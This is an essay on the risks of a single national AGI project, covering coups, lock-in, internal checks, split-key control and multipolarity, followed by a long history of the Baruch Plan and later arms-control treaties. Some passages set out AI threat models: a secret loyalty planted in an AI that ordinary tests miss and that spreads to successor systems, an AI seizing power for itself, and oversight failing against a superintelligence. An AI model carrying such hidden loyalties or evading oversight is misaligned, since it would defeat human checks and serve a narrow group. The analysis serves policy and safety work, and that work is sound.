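Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could end up serving a small group. Leaders could openly build systems that are loyal to them personally, for example in a newly automated army. Someone could plant a *secret loyalty* in an AI, a hidden tendency to serve one person. Ordinary tests miss it, and the AI might pass it on to its successors. A few people could also keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than their opponents. A single project makes secret loyalties harder to discover, because fewer independent experts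 are involved. It also makes exclusive access easier to keep, because nobody else in the country has a comparable system.

The officials in charge of a national project are a more immediate worry than its executives. Armies still consist mainly of people, so a coup by robot soldiers is some way off, but an elected leader could seize power without one. He could use AI to watch opponents, flood the country with propaganda and replace officials who refused illegal orders, while the army continued to obey him as the lawful head of government.

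A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup would make it easier for AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and they couldn't easily have other people supervise it. If this is right, people who worry mainly about losing control of AI also have a strong reason to prevent coups.

### How temporary powers become permanent

A government would probably present the merger as a temporary response to an emergency, but emergency measures can last for decades, as they did in Egypt. After Islamist soldiers assassinated President Anwar Sadat in October 1981, the government declared a state of emergency that let it detain people without charge and try civilians in special courts. Parliament kept renewing it throughout Hosni Mubarak's presidency. Mubarak promised in his 2005 election campaign to replace it with a narrower law against terrorism,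 but parliament extended it again in 2006, 2008 and 2010. It lapsed in May 2012.

Every extension of Egypt's state of emergency under Hosni Mubarak had an end date, but this did little to limit the emergency because his party dominated the parliament that voted on extensions. An uprising removed him in February 2011, less than two weeks after the army announced that it would not use force against the protesters. If the army had been made up of AI systems trained to obey the president, it would not have made that announcement.

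*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how much longer a regime could last with AGI. Regimes have ended because leaders died, successors wanted something different, subordinates rebelled or foreign powers conquered them. AGI could remove most of these causes. AI systems don't age, so a ruler or founding assembly could leave behind systems that understood its wishes in detail and applied them to new situations. These systems could also do the work of the officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel.

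Digital storage would protect an AI's goals against gradual drift. Suppose an institution stores the goals in five places, and each copy has a 1% chance of damage between checks. If the institution always restores the version that most copies share, it can lose the original only when at least three copies are damaged between the same two checks, which happens about once in 100,000 checks. With fifteen copies, it happens less than once in a trillion. This protects only against independent accidents, since every copy would contain any flaw in the original.

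Finnveden and colleagues conclude that it would be technically possible for an AGI-based institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They don't predict that anyone will do this. A single national project would begin with much less power than such an institution, and foreign rivals could still bring it down. It could lock in its goals only if it gained a decisive strategic advantage or joined with the other great powers.

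Lock-in also requires AI that reliably keeps the goals people give it. A project that can't build such AI may lose control of its systems, but it can't lock in its own goals. Progress on alignment therefore makes loss of control less likely but lock-in more likely, unless the checks on the project improve too.

Lock-in could happen without anyone planning it from the beginning. The project might first receive the sole right to train frontier models. The police and army would then adopt its AI because nothing else was as good, and legislators would use it to draft laws. By the time the project's powers came up for renewal, anyone who wanted to end them would have to rely on the project's own systems or on much weaker ones.

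This could happen quickly. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion will start within ten years, and predicts that many new ways to make arrangements permanent or long-lasting would follow in quick succession. A legislature might have to make several hard-to-reverse decisions before the next election.

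### Checks inside the project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes the most detailed checks on a project run by the US government. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run by contacting one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model while on duty so that the model couldn't manipulate the colleague. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and a board would make the final decision.

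The board would also vote before each new model's main training, before the later training that refines it, before the project used it internally and before anyone gave it more access. Each time, the technical teams would have to present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. If they couldn't, the project would have to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so pauses are likely.

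| Who provides the check | What they would do | How a leader could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Stop a training run immediately | Dismiss or intimidate people who use the power |
| Board of technical experts | Approve or refuse larger training runs and new internal uses | Appoint loyal members |
| Internal auditors | Look for broken rules and weak safety methods | Withhold records |
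| Risk monitoring team | Estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint | Ignore or suppress the estimates |
| Separate intelligence division | Judge how close foreign rivals are | Demand more alarming reports |

The last column isn't part of the proposal. Hastings-Woodhouse separates the intelligence division from the people building AGI because builders who want to go faster might exaggerate a rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their work less cautious.

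The proposal also limits how much AI may speed up the project's research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might have to review at least 30 times as much work to keep up. Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's leaders through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies use to report imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour.

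These are good protections against accidents and haste, but weaker ones against a leader who wants to misuse the project. Hastings-Woodhouse explicitly leaves the concentration of power outside the proposal's scope, apart from recommending a plan for responding to an internal coup. The president could alone halt training, but nobody would have a comparable power over how the president uses a finished model. The board would judge technical safety and have no say over strategy.

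The board's independence would also depend on who can remove its members. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them much as the heads of two American nuclear safety bodies are appointed, with Senate confirmation and no more than three of five members from one party. A two-thirds rule would then require four votes, so one party couldn't approve a dangerous step alone. But in June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from one of those bodies, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause and contrary to existing law. If a president can dismiss members this way, party limits on appointments give little protection.

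Constitutional thinkers have dealt with versions of this problem for centuries. Hall argues in *The Enlightened Absolutists* that constitutions work by deterring abuses of power, and that this begins with dividing power. The political theorist Daniel Deudney argued in *Bounding Power* (2007) that people are insecure both when nothing restrains rival powers and when nothing restrains a single dominant one. He favoured arrangements in which powers bind each other and none rules the rest.

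An AI project could divide power physically as well as legally. It could, for example, encrypt its strongest model and split the key among the executive, Congress, the courts, an allied government and an independent safety body, so that nobody could run the model unless three of the five agreed. This would restrain even a president who defied court orders, because he couldn't decrypt the model with one piece of the key. The scheme could still fail if the people who built it were dishonest, or if staff at the data centre copied the model while it was running.

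The AI itself could also make a central project hard to oversee. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always assumed that governors and governed have comparable minds. Judges can review an official's decision because they can follow the official's reasoning, but they might not be able to follow a superintelligence's. Courts and legislatures could use their own AI to help, but AI supplied by the project might have the same flaws or the same secret loyalty. Reliable oversight may therefore require AI from a second developer.

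### Expiry dates and shared control

Expiry dates sometimes succeed in ending expanded government powers. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the FBI wider powers to collect business records, including telephone records, under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. Congress renewed them several times, but they lapsed in March 2020 when the two chambers failed to agree on another renewal. An expiry date would be useful for an AI project because a leader who wanted to keep the project's powers would have to win a vote to renew them, rather than just block a repeal. But the FBI's wider powers lasted more than eighteen years, and the expiry date worked because Congress was free to refuse renewal.

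An expiry date also needs a plan for what happens next. If the law simply ended the project's monopoly, the government would still have the models, the chips and most of the country's best researchers, and no company could catch up for years. The law could instead keep competitors viable from the start. Forethought suggests limiting the central project to the main training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. For a world with several developers, Forethought also suggests limiting the leader's advantage by making it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one.

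Sharing control among states would add people whom no single president can dismiss. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines how such a project could be organised. In an interview with Hadshar, Forethought discusses the Intelsat model, which treats AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon or scientific project. The interview also covers membership and voting rules that might make an American-led coalition workable.

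Intelsat is an encouraging precedent for temporary arrangements. The American member held about 61% of the votes under the interim agreement of 1964, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited any member to 40%. But satellites didn't give the United States the means to overrule its partners. If one country hosted all the data centres of a joint AGI project, it could seize them when the interim agreement ended. The partners would be safer if they spread the data centres among several countries and held parts of the key themselves. Adding partners would slow decisions and give spies more people to recruit, and a country left outside might still fear the project enough to attack it.

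### Keeping several centres of power

These remedies are meant to recreate within one project the checks that several developers already provide. Keeping the developers separate may be simpler. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that when one organisation holds ultimate power, ambitious people compete to control it, and the most ruthless often win. When power is divided among several organisations, a person who takes over one of them doesn't gain all of it.

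*The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) makes a strategic case for pluralism. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but can't beat an authoritarian state at centralisation, so it should rely on pluralism, which China can't copy without losing control. This argument is more convincing about who may use AI and for what than about AI development, since China also has several competing developers. The essay accepts some limits on openness, for example that nobody should give unverified strangers AI that could substantially help them make a pathogen.

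The main objection to dispersing power is that several developers will go on racing. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding teams usually made disaster more likely. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues for dispersed power but concedes that it could spread dangerous biological and hacking tools and leave the world under constant threat of a takeover by one of the competitors. Breaking up a monopoly also doesn't help if nobody can then enforce rules. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) describes a "narrow corridor" of liberty between centralised control and institutional collapse.

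Developers can stay separate and still obey a common rule. Forethought suggests requiring a central body's approval before anyone trains a significantly more capable model. Two or three developers would be enough to test each other's systems and to give Congress and the courts a choice of supplier. One regulator could keep track of them. It would have much less power than a project that owned the models, because it could stop a training run but couldn't use the resulting model. This arrangement looks better than a merger as long as the regulator can enforce its decisions. The case for merging becomes much stronger if companies ignore the rules or can't protect their models from theft.

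If the US government merged its AI developers, Congress would have the most influence before the companies handed over their models, because the president would need money and new legal powers from it. Congress could refuse both until the board had its members, several institutions held the parts of the key, and outside developers had a legal right to the project's older models. Once the project was running, Congress would have to ask for these things from people who needed its approval less.

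## The attempt to put atomic energy under international control

Governments have tried once before to move from rivalry over a dangerous technology to central control of it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and in 1946 it offered to give them up once an international authority had atomic energy under control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies the attempt for lessons about AI and calls it a rare case in which influential people in a state with a monopoly seriously considered surrendering it.

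Proposals for international control of atomic energy began before the bomb was built. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start talks on controlling the weapon. He had little influence on them, and Roosevelt began to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. That September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada declared that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

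### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The State Department asked five consultants to work out what the United States should propose. David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, led the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, supplied many of the ideas. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published the result as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report because Dean Acheson chaired the committee that received it.

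The consultants began by looking for a good inspection system and concluded that inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what each plant was for. Guarding one uranium separation plant would take about 300 inspectors. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists, probably including students. Few able people would want such a job, and an agency that did no research could not look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to it. Each nation would also have a reason to cheat, because it would suspect the others of cheating.

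The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed transferring dangerous atomic work from nations to an international Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant that made bomb material, and be the only body allowed to research atomic explosives. Nations could keep safer activities, such as small research reactors, under licence. This would make inspection much easier, because any separation plant outside the Authority would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

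The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would see it, and other countries could take over the plants on theirs and prepare to respond. Barnard and colleagues wanted other nations to have enough warning to act.

The report proposed to supply nations with uranium and plutonium that had been "denatured" to work in reactors but not readily in bombs. It relied too much on this method, which other scientists criticised soon after publication and which never worked as hoped.

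The last part of the report describes a transition in which the Authority would take control first of raw materials, then of production plants, and finally of weapons. If the plan collapsed during this transition, the United States would still have plants on its own soil and would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Acheson's committee added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the outset. The plan called for early disclosure of some scientific information, which the committee thought might shorten a capable rival's five-year bomb programme by up to a year.

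Barnard and colleagues believed that the order and timing of these steps might determine whether other nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it worked. They therefore left the schedule to the diplomats. This was reasonable from an engineering standpoint, but the diplomats never agreed on a schedule.

### Who would go first

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, and he changed it. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies than the report had. In his speech of 14 June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he also demanded swift and certain punishment for violators and said no country should be able to veto it. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers on the Security Council could block such action.

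Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that would ban atomic weapons at once. Governments would have three months to destroy their stocks and, according to the newspaper report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, six months to pass laws punishing violations.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs plants that make bomb material | The Authority | The Authority | National governments |
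| First step | Survey and control of uranium | Survey and control of uranium | A ban on making and using bombs |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a later stage, left to negotiation | Once controls and punishments are working | Within three months |
| Response to violations | Early warning, then action by other states | Punishment that nobody can veto | National courts, with the Security Council veto intact |

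Baruch spent much of his effort trying to abolish the Security Council veto. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, which left no time for long debates. But the journalist Walter Lippmann and other critics pointed out that abolishing the veto would achieve little. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction would be war, and the others could threaten war with or without the Council's permission.

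The harder dispute was over the transition to international control. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would begin by opening its territory to a survey, while the United States went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, said that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium deposits. Baruch was asking it to give up both and then wait while the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have walked away after the early stages having given up very little.

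The Soviet plan had the opposite fault. It would have disarmed the United States within months on the basis of a promise, before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Gromyko defended banning the weapons before setting up controls at the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947) in February. He said that a full system of controls would take a long time to work out, and that the American plan postponed the ban "for an indefinite period". He noted that nations had already banned poison gas, and argued that a ban on atomic weapons would make it easier to agree on controls afterwards.

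A made-up example shows how two governments can reach this deadlock even if both want the finished agreement. Suppose that complete control would leave each side 20 points better off, and that a collapse halfway would leave the side that had gone first 30 points worse off. Going first is then worthwhile only if a government thinks the chance of collapse is below 40%. If the two sides took turns making smaller concessions, so that a collapse would leave a side only 15 points worse off, each could accept up to a 57% chance of collapse.

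Smaller steps were hard to design because the two sides would have given up different things. The United States could keep its bombs until the last day, but the Soviet Union could not make a plant's location secret again once inspectors had seen it. The plans also did not account for how small the American arsenal was. One military plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when there were about seven, and Truman did not know the number. The United States would have sacrificed little by destroying seven bombs while it kept the plants to make more. The larger sacrifice would have been to stop production without knowing whether the Soviet Union had stopped too.

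### The votes and the bomb programmes

On 30 December 1946 the UN commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, *New York Herald Tribune*). The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the large majority did not bring an agreement closer. OSTI's *international control*, part of a history by the US Department of Energy, describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

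The talks continued anyway, and in March 1947 the Security Council unanimously told the commission to keep working. By the autumn of 1948 the Soviet Union had partly conceded on the order of the steps, proposing that the ban and the controls start together. But it still rejected international ownership, and the Western countries still thought inspection was useless without it. That November the General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan, again without Soviet support.

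Both governments continued their bomb programmes during the negotiations. The United States exploded two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, within weeks of Baruch's speech. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort after Hiroshima and wanted to copy the American design. His scientists started their first experimental reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the UN vote.

Spies helped the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team on the American project, passed on technical information. According to the Wilson Center, Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet programme's scientific leader, wrote the requests for intelligence himself and judged what came back. The Soviet Union also printed 30,000 translated copies of the official American account of how the bomb was made, published in August 1945. News of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946 and turned many Americans against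 international control before Baruch spoke.

American officials badly misjudged how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years. He was secretly trying to buy up the world's good uranium and believed that Soviet ore was too poor to use. Few people had the information to challenge him. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, close to what Bush and Conant had predicted.

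### Calls to use the monopoly before it ended

Some people in the United States and Britain, including the American air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to stop the Soviet Union by force while only one side had the bomb. In 1947 the political theorist James Burnham called for subverting the Soviet state from within, and for air strikes if that failed. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot suggested imposing central control by force, with an ultimatum that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic plants bombed.

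The most disputed case is the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. In an article of October 1945, eight months before the Baruch Plan, he wrote that war on the Soviet Union would be justified if, after time to think, it refused to join an international confederation. In a lecture in Amsterdam, reported in October 1947 as *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, he warned that a war fought after the Soviet Union had a store of bombs would mean the end of Western Europe.

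Perkins (1994) argues that Russell wanted to threaten war, and to fight only if the Soviet Union rejected international control. In a later reply, *Response to Lackey on "Conditional Preventive War"*, Perkins adds that Russell expected the threat to succeed, and that this makes the proposal less morally objectionable. In *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, the philosopher Douglas Lackey accepts that his own account makes fewer distinctions, but maintains that Russell called for preventive war. A man who heard one of Russell's speeches remembered him saying that the United States should attack before the Soviet Union had the bomb, with no mention of an offer of international control.

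Russell's later statements do not settle whether he advocated preventive war, since he contradicted himself over the years. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", according to The Spectator (1996).

Perkins's reading fits the 1945 article better. But the threat would have avoided war only if the Soviet Union gave in, as predicted. Even if that had been 80% likely, carrying out the policy would have meant a one-in-five chance of war. The prediction was probably too hopeful, because Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb.

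Preventive attack is most tempting when a large shift in power is close and war could be won without heavy losses. American leaders thought neither condition held. They believed the Soviet bomb was years away. They also expected that in a war the Soviet army, which still had 175 divisions after sending most of its soldiers home, would overrun much of Europe. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where many important Soviet targets were. The American public wanted its soldiers home. Many officials also believed that alliances and economic aid to Europe would contain the Soviet Union without a war.

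Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last therefore made an attack less likely, but it also made a deal seem less urgent, because a government that expects to stay ahead for twenty years has little reason to share control.

The calls for war also make Soviet secrecy easier to understand. American planners lacked a list of targets, and international inspectors would have helped to provide one. Coe and Vaynman found the same conflict between proving compliance and staying safe in other arms control talks, but it was especially severe when only one side had atomic bombs.

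### Whether any agreement was possible

Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes would each have been enough to prevent an agreement. Stalin was committed to the bomb and did not want foreigners inspecting his country. Many American leaders wanted to keep the bomb because they had no other way to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Quarrels over Iran, Poland and Germany were destroying what trust remained. Better diplomacy would probably not have overcome these obstacles.

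Historians differ over how sincerely each side negotiated. Shane Maddock thinks Baruch may have designed his plan as propaganda, to make the Soviet Union look unreasonable when it refused. Others believe Baruch made his offer sincerely but would not go beyond it, since he was content for the United States to keep its lead. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1972 study, *The Baruch Plan*, calls the plan a serious attempt. Documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely, although he did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

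A few historians have considered what might have changed the outcome. Vladislav Zubok suggests that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a deal would have been easier if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong in both atomic and conventional weapons, because each could then have given up the same things at the same time.

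The pessimists have the better case for 1946. Every plan that could have satisfied Washington required inspections that Stalin would not allow. Bohr's approach is harder to rule out, because it would have started talks before Stalin saw the United States use the bomb. But Soviet spies were already at work by then, and there is no good evidence that Stalin would have responded differently.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

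This is a single case, and the circumstances were unusual. The great powers had just fought a catastrophic war as allies, and everyone had seen what the bomb did to two cities. But the dispute over who goes first could easily return with AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. An AI treaty that opened Chinese data centres to inspection while American companies went on training would repeat Baruch's mistake.

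The starting positions are more equal now, since China already builds advanced AI and trails by months. That should make it easier to match concessions. In other ways, AI looks harder to control than atomic energy was.

In 1946 governments owned or paid for nearly all atomic work, so the United States could offer to transfer its plants to an international body. Private companies build most AI, so to make a similar offer the US government would have to buy or seize some of the most valuable companies in the world, or persuade them to accept outside control.

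Barnard and colleagues could also draw a fairly clear line between dangerous plants and safe ones, and little of the economy depended on either. By contrast, the same AI chips can run a customer service program by day and train a dangerous model at night. An international authority could own all data centres above some very large size, and any other site that large would be a violation, as a separation plant outside the authority's control would have been. But companies would need large sites for ordinary services, and these would have to come under the authority too.

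Software is also easier to copy than a bomb. A government that has dismantled its bombs needs time to replace them, because it has to produce new material or divert some from a reactor. But a hidden copy of a deleted model would be ready at once. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that atomic bombs are expensive to build and hard to hide, and predicts that weaponised AI will be neither. That prediction is more true of using a finished model than of training one, so controls on training could still work much like controls on uranium.

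The comparison between chips and uranium has limits. A bomb needs a certain amount of fissionable material, and there is a limit to how far new discoveries can reduce that amount, so Baruch's warning time of 12 months would have changed slowly. Because AI compute is growing fast, the response window in Gan's model of a pause roughly halves in two years. Negotiations alone could take longer than that, since the UN commission spent more than two years without settling its first stage.

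Nuclear rivalry also became more stable in one respect as arsenals grew, because a country that can destroy its enemy after absorbing an attack gains little from more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no similar plateau for AI, so a government might never feel it had enough AI capability to stop seeking more.

Some people conclude that a single world authority is too much to ask of governments. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The UN dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952, and the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was meant only to limit the spread of weapons. This is fair evidence of what governments were willing to accept, but they accepted the weaker agency after the arms race had begun, and the two main rivals kept their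 arsenals.

Finally, everyone could tell when the American monopoly ended. Within a week of the Soviet test, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from it, and Truman announced the news in September 1949. Training a decisive AI system would leave no such trace, so rivals would face the missed breakthroughs and false alarms that Arnold described.

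## When states accept or resist central control

Governments never agreed on central control of atomic energy, but they have since accepted other limits on dangerous technology. A government deciding whether to join such an agreement can compare joining with refusing. Say the agreement is worth A to it if it holds and B if it collapses, that it holds with probability h, and that refusing is worth R. The government should join if

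h × A + (1 − h) × B > R

States are more likely to accept central control under five conditions. Their leaders have to believe in a shared danger, which lowers the value of refusing. They have to gain more from the agreement than they could get outside it. The agreement is more likely to hold if they can verify compliance with its terms and if only a few parties are essential to it. They also need some assurance that a partner won't use the agreement to dominate them later.

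In a made-up example, a leader and a follower compete for 100 points of future power and wealth. Without an agreement, the leader expects 60 and the follower 40, unless the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. An agreement has an 80% chance of holding, and would give each side 50 if it held and 20 if it collapsed. Joining is therefore worth an average of 44 points to each side, ignoring any risk of catastrophe under the agreement. The follower gains by joining even if it thinks the race is safe, but the leader gains only if it thinks the race has more than about a 27% chance of ending in catastrophe.

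If the follower thinks there is a 25% chance that the leader would use the agreement to take everything, the value it places on joining falls to 34, and it should refuse unless it puts the chance of catastrophe above 15%.

An agreement that needs more parties is less likely to last, because any of them can leave. If each party has a 95% chance of staying for ten years, an agreement that needs two parties has a 90% chance of lasting that long, and one that needs ten has a 60% chance.

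### Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, is a bargain between unequal countries. The five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return got access to peaceful nuclear technology.

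President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and about 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have these weapons, since countries such as West Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built bombs. Each had hostile neighbours and no ally it fully trusted to defend it. India also objected that the treaty let five countries keep nuclear weapons while prohibiting them for the rest. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty requires only three months' notice to leave. Inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s while they were visiting the sites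 it had declared.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is good evidence that many weaker countries will accept an unequal arrangement, at least if someone protects them. But the five nuclear powers gave up almost nothing when they joined, so the treaty is weak evidence that the strongest countries will accept limits. A similar treaty for AI might stop a third country from building frontier systems, but it would leave the United States and China racing. If it let only the United States keep frontier AI, China would be in India's position under the NPT. China itself stayed out of the NPT until 1992 and at first denounced it as a way to protect the superpowers' monopoly.

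### Protecting the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Every country has joined, and together they have eliminated nearly 99% of these substances.

The United States, the largest consumer of ozone-depleting chemicals, had a strong reason to cut its use whatever other countries did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the first round of cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $1.3 trillion, mainly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. No such estimate exists for AI, where a country that stops alone loses its lead and may not be any safer.

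The treaty also made it expensive to stay out. Members could not trade the restricted chemicals with non-members, so each new member left the remaining outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the first to join did not have to bear the costs alone. An AI treaty could similarly take effect only once countries with, say, 90% of advanced chips had ratified it.

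Poorer countries had done little to cause the problem and didn't want to pay to fix it. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members created a fund to cover their costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to be added if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol also leaves evidence in the air, so it can be detected in a way that a secret AI training run cannot. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers.

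An AI treaty could also include a trade penalty, with members refusing to sell chips to anyone outside it. This would seriously threaten most countries, but China less so. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could still buy because China was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. The threat will weaken as China catches up.

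### Limits between two rivals

American and Soviet arms control is the closest of the three cases to a deal between the United States and China. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, and the Baruch Plan failed. By 1972 each could destroy the other, so neither had to fear that a limit would leave it helpless. Their first agreement froze the number of missile launchers, with 1,054 land-based launchers for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The United States accepted the lower number partly because it was ahead in other ways, including bombers and missiles with several warheads.

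The two governments chose limits that satellites could check. Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, and the agreement left warheads unlimited. Both countries more than doubled their strategic warheads during the 1970s. An AI treaty that limited chips but not algorithms would have the same weakness.

Inspectors came much later, under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each side kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. Reaching that treaty took fifteen years of experience with easier agreements and a Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to end the rivalry. But the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002 and the medium-range treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

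| Condition | NPT | Montreal Protocol | US-Soviet limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared danger | Nuclear war involving many more countries | Skin cancer and other harm from a thinner ozone layer | Nuclear war and the cost of the arms race |
| Essential parties | Every country able to build a bomb | A few large producers at first, then nearly everyone | Two |
| Checking | Inspections, which missed Iraq's secret programme | Trade records and air samples | Satellites, later joined by inspectors |
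| Gain over refusing | Peaceful technology, and often an ally's protection | Better health, access to trade and help with costs | A more predictable and cheaper rivalry |
| Assurance against domination | Weak for countries without a nuclear ally | Hardly needed | Each side kept enough weapons to retaliate |

The ozone treaty met the conditions best and went furthest, but it required governments to give up a product for which chemical companies could develop substitutes. Frontier AI may be worth far more to its owners and has no obvious substitute. The arms agreements are therefore a better guide to what the United States and China might accept, at least at first. They set narrow limits that each side could check for itself, and neither side had to hand over its weapons to a central authority.

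### What Washington and Beijing say about global rules

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. But the administration was open to some kinds of international oversight. A day earlier, Donald Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons.

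The American position was much the same a year later. In September 2026, Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. In Shenzhen that November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) adds that he described some elements of the technology as harmful and in need of careful management.

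Chatham House attributes the American position to the country's lead in AI. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so Washington can regulate them itself and has nothing to gain from a treaty that binds them. The leader in the example behaves the same way when it sees little danger. But Trump and Kratsios have objected mainly to global bodies. They might more easily accept an agreement between two governments that each kept its own regulator, as in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

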